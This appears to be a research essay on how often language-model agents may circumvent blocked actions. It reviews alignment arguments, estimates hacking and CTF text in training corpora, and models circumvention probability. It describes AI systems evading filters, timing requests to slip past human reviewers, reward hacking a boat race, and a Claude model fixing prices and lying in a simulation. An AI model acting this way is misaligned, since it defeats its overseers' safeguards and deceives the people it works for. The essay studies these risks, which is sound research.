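# Circumvention in human text: what hacking write-ups, workarounds and AI fiction teach language-model agents

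## The claim that language models would find circumvention unconventional

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents often meet refusals, such as a rejected password, a download stopped by a filter or a read-only folder. A blocked action is one that the environment refuses because of a permission, rule or safeguard. Circumvention means getting the result of a blocked action anyway, by defeating or evading the restriction without authority to do so.

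How often language-model agents will try to circumvent restrictions is disputed in AI safety. One argument that they will rarely try is based on the text they learn from. People who need a file do not conventionally break into anything to get it, so an agent that proposes what people would propose should seldom think of breaking in. But people have also written a great deal about defeating restrictions. Contestants in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, where the task is to break into a prepared system, publish write-ups of how they did it. Users trade jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model do what it was safety-trained to refuse. System administrators post workarounds, and novelists have written for decades about machines that escape their makers. Whether such writing undermines the argument depends partly on how much of it there is and partly on how a model gets from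 text to action.

### From predicting text to proposing an action

Developers begin with pretraining. They take the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and adjust the model to predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These documents make up the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, mostly from the web. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the standard term "base model" for a model that has gone through only pretraining.

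A base model can imitate an assistant to some extent without further training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful answer. Developers now also change the model itself through post-training, which covers all later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, where developers score the model's responses and make the high-scoring ones more probable.

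A language model becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a design in which ordinary software stores the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations as sentences in a file. The software passes the relevant sentences to the model, the model generates a plan, and the software carries it out and records what happened. In one experiment with a simulated town, an agent named Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing the other residents.

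When an agent proposes an action, the model samples text naming that action from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so an action with negligible probability will almost never come up. A model's pretraining prior is the distribution over actions in a given situation that it learned in pretraining. The reassuring answer is a claim that circumvention has very low probability under this prior.

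### Four responses to a refused download

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a chart, and making it requires a software package from an outside website. The company's network filter blocks the download. The agent then has four options.

1. Stop and report. It tells the analyst that the filter refused the download and that the chart is not done.
2. Ask for permission. It asks the analyst or the network administrator to approve the site.
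3. Take a permitted alternative, meaning another route to the goal that the restriction allows. The company may keep its own approved copy of the package, or software already on the machine may draw the chart.
4. Circumvent. It gets the package past the filter by a route the filter was there to close, or with a credential that nobody gave it for the purpose.

Discussions of agent behaviour often fail to distinguish circumvention from asking permission or using a permitted alternative. A permitted alternative and a circumvention can look alike in a log, where each appears as a refusal, then a different command, then success. English speakers call both of them workarounds. Even the commands may be identical, because the difference is whether the agent had authority, which is seldom visible in the command. If the administrator blocked the website because nobody had scanned its files, the company's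 own scanned copy of the package is an acceptable substitute. If the administrator blocked the package itself, say over its licence, then fetching a copy from anywhere defeats the restriction. Requests for permission can also be hard to classify, since an agent that misleads the administrator into approving the site has in a sense asked, but has also circumvented the restriction.

A deeper reason for the confusion is that the same process can produce both an acceptable workaround and a circumvention. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how a goal-directed search whose best option is closed moves to the most similar option that still reaches the goal and does not trigger the prohibition. Businesses often do the same when a law closes off a profitable practice, adopting a neighbouring one that barely satisfies the letter of the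 law. After a refused download, anyone would want a competent assistant to look for the next-best route, which could be an approved copy or a hole in the filter.

### Why a search over all strategies is a problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed a design rule under which an AI would not consider the hole in the filter at all. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that human operators and an advanced AI should by design never come into conflict, and that no part of the AI should search for ways to hurt the operators or outwit their safeguards. Under this rule, developers who do not want a system on the internet should first think about how to build one that would not try to do anything there even if it were connected, and then leave it unconnected anyway. The disconnection is a backup, like the containment shell around a nuclear reactor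 that is designed not to melt down.

A planner that searches all strategies breaks this rule almost automatically. If its goal is to get the package onto the machine, it considers possible courses of action and keeps those that would achieve this. They include asking the administrator, but also every way of evading the filter, unless something in the planner's criterion rules evasion out. On Yudkowsky's view, the fault occurs as soon as the search runs, whether or not it finds anything, because the network's safety then depends on the filter's designer having thought of every route the planner might find. He adds that harmless goals also lead to such searches. An agent that looks hard enough for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

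Prohibitions do not obviously fix this. In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness and then penalise it for administering heroin. It turns to cocaine, then to researching a drug that isn't on the list of banned ones, then to paying humans to give people the heroin. The example assumes a setting with too many options for anyone to list every close substitute for the forbidden act. Such a list is possible in noughts and crosses, where the board has nine squares, but not for the ways a file might reach a computer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is generally more hopeful about human-like and even alien AI motives, concedes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that his arguments do not remove this worry when an AI has some long-term goals.

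All of this describes a planner that considers every possible action. An agent built on a language model may not do that. It samples from a learned distribution, and if that distribution is concentrated on what people would ordinarily do, the agent may never sample the actions that the filter fails to block.

### The argument from human-like proposals

Put as premises, the hopeful argument runs:

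1. An agent's proposals follow human text. Faced with a situation, it tends to propose what people would propose.
2. People seldom defeat restrictions in order to reach ordinary goals.
3. So an agent with an ordinary goal will seldom propose defeating a restriction.

If the conclusion holds, a language-model agent comes close to satisfying Yudkowsky's principle even though no one designed it to. But the wording obscures a gap between the first premise, which is about human text, and the second, which is about human conduct. The two can differ, since hardly anyone writes about the times they read an error message and gave up.

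Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes come closest to this argument, but each defends only part of it or a related claim. Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects AI systems to resemble humans partly because they learn mostly from human-written text. Byrnes thinks the technical problem of alignment is very hard, but he grants in *Foom & Doom 2* that imitation largely explains the competent behaviour of today's language models. He worries about a later kind of AI that would learn differently. Neither is committed to the claim that people seldom defeat restrictions.

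Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the idea most directly to agents. They contrast language agents with older systems that learned purely from reward. One of these, playing a boat-racing game, scored points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. They argue that a language agent told to "try to win the race" would have no reason to do this, because the model's common sense about what winning means shapes the plan. They also expect such agents to act for reasons that people can follow, unlike AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose 37th move in one match looked like a mistake to commentators but proved pivotal. Using one set of illustrative numbers, they estimate that language agents cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI from about 10% to about 0.05%. On more modest assumptions, it falls to 1.9%.

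Their reasoning works well against misunderstood goals, but in the case of the refused download, an agent that slips the package past the filter has understood that the analyst wants a chart, and its reasons are easy to follow. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would presumably answer that developers can write the constraint into the agent's instructions in plain language, alongside the goal. That may well help, but the argument then no longer rests on what people conventionally do.

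Cohen and Hutter give the most careful defence of the view that a system trained to imitate humans would be safe, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider an advanced system trained purely to imitate humans and ask whether it would take total control of humanity and then let humanity die out. They point out that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, but an advanced imitator is assumed to be a good one. They then rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behaviour.

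I

t matters a good deal that the human record they appeal to contains no cases at all. For world takeover that is plainly right. For getting round a network filter it is plainly wrong, since office workers do it and some of them explain online how they did. An imitator that circumvented now and then would be a perfectly good imitation of somebody. Cohen and Hutter do not claim otherwise, as their subject is extinction and not everyday blocks, but it means that their argument cannot simply be scaled down.

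A bit of arithmetic shows how much depends on the starting frequency. Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning often penalise it for drifting from a familiar "base policy", a policy being a rule that gives each action a probability. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\beta$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

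Suppose the agent can only circumvent or not circumvent at the refused download, and reward pushes it towards circumventing half the time. The penalty for that shift is about 6.2 units if the base policy circumvents once in a million cases, and about 0.8 if it circumvents once in twenty (both frequencies are invented for illustration). Staying close to human-like behaviour therefore gives little protection against acts that are merely uncommon in that behaviour, though it protects well against acts that are nearly absent from it.

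*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a further problem, which applies even to the nearly absent acts. The base policy is usually trained to imitate people whom developers trust, and when it is uncertain what those people would do, it can assign some probability to acts they would never perform. The paper shows that keeping an agent close to a Bayesian imitator does not guarantee that the agent stays close to the trusted people.

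### Two objections, one about the text and one about reasoning

Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, objects directly to the hopeful argument. He expects a base model to be capable of all the good, bad and weird behaviour that people and fictional characters show on the internet, and to show it in roughly the same proportions. He thinks post-training and prompting can change those proportions dramatically, but that developers do not yet know how to train a behaviour out of a model entirely. If he is right, the premise that people seldom resort to circumvention implies only that a model will seldom do so, and an agent that meets thousands of refusals a day will still make regular attempts.

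In *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, Dearnaley argues that a model would be unlikely to invent sustained lying from nothing during post-training, because lying is complicated: the liar has to keep a false story consistent and separate from the truth. But pretraining has already given the model millions of human examples, and reinforcement learning that accidentally rewards a little deceit can build on what the model learned from them. The same reasoning applies to circumvention. An agent rewarded for finished charts, with no check on how it got the package, would not have to invent a way past the filter.

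This style of explanation can imply too much. The internet also contains stories of AIs that turn the universe into paperclips, but that does not mean an ordinary assistant will do so. Dearnaley agrees, because the stories nearly always present the behaviour as a disaster, so a model is unlikely to produce it unless the prompt casts it as a bad AI. This reply is sensible, but it changes the claim, because the proportion that matters is then the one found in contexts like the agent's own. When a download is refused, a forum thread in which an administrator gets round a broken proxy will count for more than any number of heist novels.

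Marks and colleagues still give some reason to take the objection seriously. They find AI assistants strikingly human-like, and they expect dangerous behaviour to look familiar too, arising from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Price-fixing is against the rules, but it is also a very conventional form of business misconduct.

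Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI alignment, has a separate objection that would hold even if the corpus contained no circumvention. He imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and has been trained by its developers to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions bring long delays. Human reviewers cause the delays, but the AI cannot pursue that thought, so it treats the delay as another technical obstacle. It restates the problem as an abstract puzzle about nodes and connections, a method that has worked on other problems, and finds a solution, which is to send the request on a particular weekday after a dozen or so smaller ones. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, although no single step looked like deception.

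An agent facing the refused download could do the same. It might attribute the failure to an unreliable connection, never thinking of evading a filter, and try the ordinary remedies until one happened to get the package through. Soares argues that evading the safeguard really would serve the goal, and that general problem-solving is good at finding things that serve the goal. Training a system to avoid certain thoughts does not change that fact, and developers cannot train away the habit of looking at a problem from another angle without crippling the system.

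It is unclear how much weight this objection deserves. Soares calls his own story fanciful and overly specific, and it concerns a more capable system than the hopeful argument has in mind. A well-trained system might also check whether the finished plan would get round the reviewers, even if each step looked innocent. Soares accepts that such a solution is possible in principle but doubts that anyone understands these systems well enough to build it. Still, his objection shows that human-like steps are not enough for premise 1, because a series of conventional steps can produce a plan that no one would conventionally propose.

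### Knowing how and being likely to try

Dearnaley's discussion of what a model is "capable of" conflates two questions that need different evidence. One is whether the model knows how to circumvent a restriction, and the other is its propensity, meaning how often it does so unprompted.

Knowledge is the easier of the two to establish, because one can ask the model. When Dearnaley asked ChatGPT to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is, it said Antarctica. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a case in which InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, explained how to steal without getting caught. Both models clearly had the relevant knowledge, but neither exchange shows how often the model would lie to or steal from a user who had asked for a chart.

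To measure a model's propensity for circumvention, a researcher has to block an action, say nothing about getting round the block, and count how often the model tries to do so over many trials. A model that knows a great deal about circumvention may rarely try it, while one that knows little may try often but clumsily, and fail. A CTF write-up almost certainly adds to what a model knows. Whether it also makes circumvention more likely when an office network filter blocks the analyst's download depends on how far the model treats the filter like a contest.

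## How much hacking and security text training corpora contain

Most of what is known about the amount of circumvention in training text comes from counts of cybersecurity text, a broader category, much of which is news, product pages and defensive advice. The researchers who made the counts wanted training data for security models and were not studying how agents behave. Their totals differ by a factor of six or more, but the counts give a rough idea of the scale.

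### Counting with a classifier

Large training corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the public web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. Developers seldom train on it raw because of its duplicates and junk. FineWeb is a cleaned version that anyone can download. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), about a third of the raw pages that pass a language check remain after FineWeb's cleaning, so a count made in FineWeb leaves out most of the web.

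Corpora of trillions of tokens are too large for people to read, so researchers use a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a page is to be about security. They train it on known security pages and ordinary ones, run it over the whole corpus, and keep the pages that score above a cut-off. Then they remove duplicates, which matters a lot for this kind of count. Common Crawl revisits the same sites and FineWeb removes repeats only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times.

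Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *RedSage*. Their classifier found about 125 million security documents, containing 89.8 billion tokens, in FineWeb's crawls from 2013 to 2024. The proportion of security text rose steadily over those years. They trained the classifier on 4.6 million texts from Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and a repository of scientific papers, using forum categories, tags and keywords as labels.

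This is about half a percent of FineWeb. The paper states 0.77%, but its other figures do not support that. Its appendix lists the 104 crawls actually used, which total 17.2 trillion tokens in 24.5 billion documents. The share is then 0.52% of tokens and 0.51% of documents, and a table in the same appendix gives exactly these values. The main text describes FineWeb as about 15 trillion tokens, which would make the share 0.60%. A share of 0.77% would require a corpus of about 11.7 trillion tokens, and the paper mentions none of that size.

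The count of 125 million FineWeb documents depends on the classifier's accuracy. On a test set of web articles, 94% of the pages it flagged were about security, but security pages were far more common in that set than they are on the web. The test scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the other pages. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged some 245 million FineWeb documents, about twice as many as it flagged in total. It must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary web pages, but how much smaller is unclear, and a good part of the 125 million could be false alarms.

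The amount of duplication is harder to determine. Suryanto and colleagues added general educational text to their collection before removing duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens. The general text came to at most about 27 billion tokens, so the collection contains between about 20 and 47 billion tokens of distinct security text.

Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMUS*, ran the same kind of search over FineWeb and found far less security text. Their classifier scored pages from 0 to 1, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether fifty pages from each band of scores were about security. Below 0.003, fewer than half were, so they set the cut-off there.

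| Count | Documents | Tokens | Tokens after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues | 125 million | 89.8 billion | 20–47 billion (inferred) |
| Yu and colleagues, cut-off 0.003 | 20.3 million | 15.3 billion | 2.57 billion |
| Yu and colleagues, cut-off 0.9 | 2.0 million | 1.21 billion | 0.23 billion |

Moving the cut-off changes the answer more than tenfold, and neither setting is correct. The two teams also trained their classifiers on different examples of security text. One used largely forum posts and the other mostly vulnerability records and security companies' websites, so I would not expect the classifiers to agree about a hobbyist's post on getting into an old router. A third team's paper, *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), lists 12.2 billion tokens of web text filtered for security, a little below the 15.3 billion that Yu and colleagues found. A better count may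 be possible with *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 24-trillion-token corpus in which every document is already labelled by topic and format.

### How much of it describes breaking in

These totals include articles on configuring a firewall as well as articles on getting through one. The 191 million tokens that Yu and colleagues used as examples of security text give some idea of the mixture. About half are short vulnerability records, and a third come from company websites, including product descriptions and FAQs. Suryanto and colleagues gathered a separate 700 million tokens of reference material, and its two largest items are tutorials from a computing education site and the technical standards for internet protocols.

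The available numbers for text that explains or narrates breaking into computer systems come from hand-assembled collections. Suryanto and colleagues selected 4,032 documents on offensive security skills, totalling 37.8 million tokens. About half of those tokens are in 1,384 articles from one hacking tutorial site. Another 11 million are in 596 capture-the-flag (CTF) write-ups, which average about 18,500 tokens each, far longer than a typical web page. The rest are in collections of tricks and community tutorials.

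Some larger collections contain only write-ups. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,188 write-ups for *Cyber-Zero*, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 contests between 2017 and 2025. They started from CTFtime, a website where contestants post or link to their solutions. They excluded write-ups shorter than 1,000 characters, those without a verifiable flag (the hidden string that proves a contestant got in), and those from contests reserved for testing. Many CTFtime entries were little more than a link to somebody's blog, so the full account is on the web but not in the collection.

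In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) scraped more than 10,000 write-ups from the same website, covering over 700 contests in five years, and kept 1,084. They required at least thirty lines of text, a description of the challenge, and no images or outside links. Those rules are sensible for building a test, but a language model can still learn from a write-up with missing screenshots.

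None of these collections includes every CTF write-up on the web. If the 10,000 scraped write-ups were as long on average as the 596 above, which is surely an overestimate, they would total about 185 million tokens, or a thousandth of one percent of FineWeb. Even if the web held ten times as many, they would make up only about a hundredth of one percent.

Code repositories hold more material of this kind. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language security model whose training corpus includes 952 documents from the Spanish edition of HackTricks, a well-known hacking handbook; 566 from its companion on cloud systems; and 139 from a catalogue of attack inputs. These counts are small, but people copy and translate such handbooks, so a corpus may contain the same advice many times.

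Databases contribute far more entries but much less narrative. Yu and colleagues include 559,054 vulnerability records, averaging 175 tokens each, and Suryanto and colleagues include 194,134 from the US government's database, averaging 310 tokens. Records this short have room to name a flaw and the products it affects, but seldom to describe how anyone exploited it.

### How filtering and late training change the share

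FineWeb's cleaning rules probably remove hacking text at a higher rate than other text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb adopted most of the rules of C4, an earlier cleaned corpus, including one that drops any document containing a curly bracket. C4's makers wanted only natural language, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes, and curly brackets are a sign of program code. In tests the rule removed only 2.8% of tokens. But exploits are programs, and contest organisers usually write their flags inside curly brackets, so the rule drops a write-up that prints its flag even if it contains no code. Both large counts above used FineWeb, so they probably understate the amount of this kind of text. Developers who add code repositories to their training data put some of it back.

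Many developers then apply a quality filter, which scores the remaining pages and keeps those that score highest. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token corpus into 24 formats and compared the proportions before and after two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, while DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Question-and-answer forums rose from 0.8% of the corpus to 1.2% under FineWeb-Edu and 2.6% under DCLM-fasttext. Tutorials rose from 3.6% to 6.7% and 5.1%, respectively. Product pages fell from 11.5% to 4.1% and 2.8%, and news articles also fell.

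Hacking guides are mostly tutorials and forum answers, while a lot of defensive security text is news and marketing. Quality filters may well therefore tilt security text towards hacking guides, though Wettig and colleagues did not measure security separately. A larger share does not necessarily mean more text. Under DCLM-fasttext, the share of forum answers tripled, but their total fell from about 1.6 billion tokens to 0.8 billion because the filtered sets held only about 30 billion tokens.

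The mixture can change much more sharply near the end of training. Some developers add a stage called mid-training, between pretraining and post-training, that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) built such a set for a security model. They had a language model rewrite 64.7 million tokens of source material as textbook chapters, paraphrases, analyses, and questions with answers. The resulting set had 976 million tokens, about 96% of them on security, compared with half a percent in FineWeb.

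That mix is meant for a specialist model, and a general-purpose assistant would not be trained on anything like it. The content was mostly reference and defensive material, such as vulnerability records, government guidance and detection rules. It included descriptions of attack techniques, but the list of sources has no CTF write-ups. A late-stage training mix can therefore be nearly all security text and still contain few accounts of break-ins.

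Security text is also usually a small share of post-training data. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) estimates that security prompts make up less than 1% of several public post-training datasets, though a few contain noticeably more.

### What the counts leave out

All of these figures describe public data. The companies behind the leading models train on private corpora, which may include licensed books, purchased archives and code that no outsider can search. Common Crawl also lacks pages behind a login, including much of social media, where people share a lot of informal advice about workarounds. FineWeb is an English corpus, so it would not include the Spanish version of HackTricks.

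A more serious gap, for the question of agents, is advice that no classifier would label as security. The analyst's blocked download from the previous section is an example. Someone with the same problem will probably ask about it on a forum for their programming language, under a tag for the package installer, and the replies may include a way past the company filter. A classifier trained on forum tags would label that thread as software installation, so it would most likely add nothing to the 89.8 billion tokens, even though it may be closer to the agent's situation than any CTF write-up. Fiction about machines that escape would mostly go uncounted too.

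The web also now contains text written by models about breaking into systems, much of it too recent for crawls that stop in 2024. Zhuo and colleagues used their write-ups to generate 9,464 simulated transcripts, in which one model plays a contestant typing commands and another plays the computer responding. Suryanto and colleagues turned their 4,032 offensive security documents, which contained 37.8 million tokens, into 38,870 conversations containing 52.3 million. Agent transcripts are especially relevant because they have the same form as an agent's own work, a command followed by a result and then another command. If later crawls include them, future models will learn from records of earlier models attacking systems.

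### Small shares and large amounts

Half a percent of FineWeb is still 90 billion tokens. If just 1% of those tokens came from accounts of breaking into computer systems (a hypothetical share), that would be about 900 million tokens, more than twenty times the size of the curated offensive-security collection.

Pretraining corpora seem to contain plenty of hacking text for models to learn from. Suryanto and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base, a fairly small general-purpose base model, on multiple-choice questions written from their offensive-security documents. It got 88.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and 88.7% after further training on their security corpora. Ordinary pretraining had already taught it nearly everything about hacking that this test could detect. Ji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about older models, which did well on multiple-choice questions drawn from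 CTF write-ups.

Text that makes up a small share of the training data can still measurably change what a model knows if it is concentrated late in training. Ovadia and colleagues built a mid-training set about 0.003% the size of the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3-8B-Base had learned from. They gave two copies of the model identical fine-tuning, but put only one through mid-training first. That copy averaged 62.4 on security tests, and the other averaged 57.6.

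These results all concern knowledge, and the share of security text in a corpus is an even poorer guide to propensity. Roughly half a percent of FineWeb's tokens come from pages the classifier labeled as security. For an agent whose download has just failed, the relevant figure is how often people get past the filter in text about similar situations, which could be far above or below half a percent.

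## From frequency in text to probability at a blocked action

A language model's prediction after a refused download depends on its whole context, including the analyst's request, the commands run so far and the filter's error message. Even a corpus full of hacking text could make circumvention unlikely here if none of that text resembles work on an office network. Circumvention could also be likely without any hacking text in the corpus, if people who write about refused downloads usually describe getting past the filter.

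### What follows a refusal

The obvious way to find the right number is to count. One would look up every place in the corpus where the agent's exact context occurs and see how often a circumvention comes next. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, makes this kind of count for single tokens. For a context $x$ and a next token $t$, it is

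$$P(t\mid x)=\frac{\text{count}(x\text{ followed by }t)}{\text{count}(x)}.$$

A model able to represent any function would reach the lowest possible pretraining loss by predicting exactly these fractions. Izzo compared them with the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The two matched almost perfectly for a fifth of the sampled contexts. The best matches were mostly templates and code with only one usual continuation. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the match got worse as the real continuations became more varied. People do many different things after a refusal, so the match may be poor there too.

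Counting exact matches soon fails, because a string of even twenty tokens rarely occurs twice in a corpus except in copied passages, and an agent's context is far longer. The model has to generalise from documents that are similar in some respect. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden "concept" behind the text, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and predicts how a document with that concept would continue. They trained small models on artificial documents built this way. The models could then pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the documents having such concepts. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, in which a few Reddit-like sentences can put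 a model into a "Reddit mode".

The same idea, with types of document as the hidden variable, gives a formula for circumvention:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,P(c\mid k,x)$$

- $x$ is the agent's whole context, ending with the refusal.
- $c$ is the event that the next action is a circumvention, however the model words it.
- $k$ is a type of document, such as a troubleshooting thread.
- $P(k\mid x)$ is the probability that a text beginning with $x$ is of type $k$.
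- $P(c\mid k,x)$ is the probability that circumvention comes next if it is.

For a base model, $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the pretraining prior assigns to circumvention given $x$. The formula holds for any probability distribution, provided every document belongs to exactly one type, so it can't be wrong about language models. The claim that could be wrong is that a model's predictions change as if it were working out what type of document it is in.

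### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the refused download could belong to three types of document. None of the numbers below comes from data.

| Document type | $P(k\mid x)$ | $P(c\mid k,x)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting thread | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.1800 |
| Workplace procedure | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.0078 |
| Hacking write-up | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1968 |

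The agent circumvents about one time in five. Now take out the write-ups and scale up the other two weights so that they again sum to one. The total falls only to about 0.190. Circumvention follows nine refusals in ten in the write-ups, but they have so little weight that they supply less than a twentieth of the total. Lowering the figure for troubleshooting threads from 0.30 to 0.05 would do far more, cutting the total to about 0.047. In this example, then, the main thing to find out is what people advise in ordinary troubleshooting threads. (The calculation also assumes that taking out the write-ups changes nothing else the model has learned, which is doubtful.)

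If the context looks more like a hacking write-up, so that the weight of that type rises to 0.50 and the other two weights keep the same ratio to each other, the total changes to about 0.545.

A corpus share does enter the calculation, but only as a starting point. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(k\mid x)\propto P(k)\,P(x\mid k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of type $k$ in the corpus and $P(x\mid k)$ is how likely a document of that type is to contain a context like this one. Suppose write-ups make up 0.01% of a corpus, which is about the upper end of the rough estimate for CTF write-ups in FineWeb. If the agent's context is 100 times as likely in a write-up as in other text, write-ups get a weight of about 0.01. If it is 10,000 times as likely, they get about 0.50. Details such as a named target machine, a folder of attack tools and a hidden string to find could easily multiply up to the larger factor.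 An agent asked for a chart would meet few of them, while one working for a security team might meet all of them every day.

Some evidence suggests that the form of a text can outweigh its content. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in thirty well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About half of their answers to the altered riddles gave an inventive reading where a literal one would do. People got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

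A refusal written up like a contest puzzle might trigger the same habit of treating an obstacle as something to beat. But the riddle result may also reflect recall of particular texts, as well as a general "riddle mode". The models could complete many of the original riddles almost word for word, and the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to miss the altered version. An agent, by contrast, will seldom meet a refusal that is a near-copy of a famous one.

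### What people write down

Each $P(c\mid k,x)$ describes text, and text is a biased record of what people do. Someone who gets a download working can post the fix, and other people with the same error message will search for it. Asking the administrator and waiting leaves nothing to post, and the request stays in a company ticket system that web crawlers don't read.

A small difference in conduct can become a large one on the page. Suppose that 5% of office workers who meet a refused download get round the filter, and the rest ask or wait. If one in ten of the first group writes about it, and one in a thousand of the others does, then 84% of the accounts describe circumvention. A model that learned these accounts perfectly would badly misjudge office workers. (These numbers are invented too.)

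Write-ups of break-ins also favor success. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on AI agents that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. It notes that the CTF write-ups Zhuo and colleagues collected for training overrepresent successful attack paths relative to failed attempts. Contestants often mention dead ends, but their accounts normally end with capturing the flag, and a team that gave up on a challenge has little reason to publish. So in this material a blocked action tends to be followed by another attempt, and one eventually succeeds. The survey describes producing realistic records of failure to balance the training data as an unsolved problem.

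Selection can also work in the other direction. An employee who broke a company rule has reason to keep quiet about it, whereas employers publish many policies that tell staff to ask first. If the workers who got round the filter were no more likely to write about it than the others, only 5% of the accounts would describe circumvention. For technical problems, the bias probably favours circumvention, because a fix is more worth sharing than a wait. The size of the bias is hard to estimate because doing so would require a record of the refusals that nobody wrote about.

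### How strongly text frequency shapes output

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 was influenced by how common an answer was even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where a model that had learned the task should be able to ignore frequency. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of them when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it was wrong, it often gave a more ordinary sentence, such as one in which people's names "were changed" instead of "were chanted". It also did better on common versions of the task, scoring at least 50% on the three shifts that people use most online and under 3% on all the others.

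Their explanation is again Bayes' rule. A model picks an output that scores well on

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

If the model had learned exactly how input and output are related, the first factor would rule out every answer but one. What it has learned is noisy, so several answers remain possible, and the second factor favours the most common of them.

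Those models are now old, and reasoning has weakened the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On most tasks, o1 did almost as well on rare versions as on common ones, though a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also used more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable.

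Later tests fit this pattern. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models scored almost perfectly on 25 classic puzzles, but often gave the stock solutions to altered versions where those solutions no longer worked. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the models that did not reason step by step did worst on a similar comparison of classic and altered probability problems. The nine models in the riddle study also answered without extended reasoning, so that study's figures probably overstate the effect for an agent that thinks before it acts.

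The most relevant result for an agent facing a restriction may be about everyday questions in which a constraint rules out a tempting option. Told that a car wash is 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions of this sort for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. They attribute the errors to associations that are very common in pretraining text, such as the one between short distances and walking, but they took these associations from a study of human word association and did not count them in any corpus.

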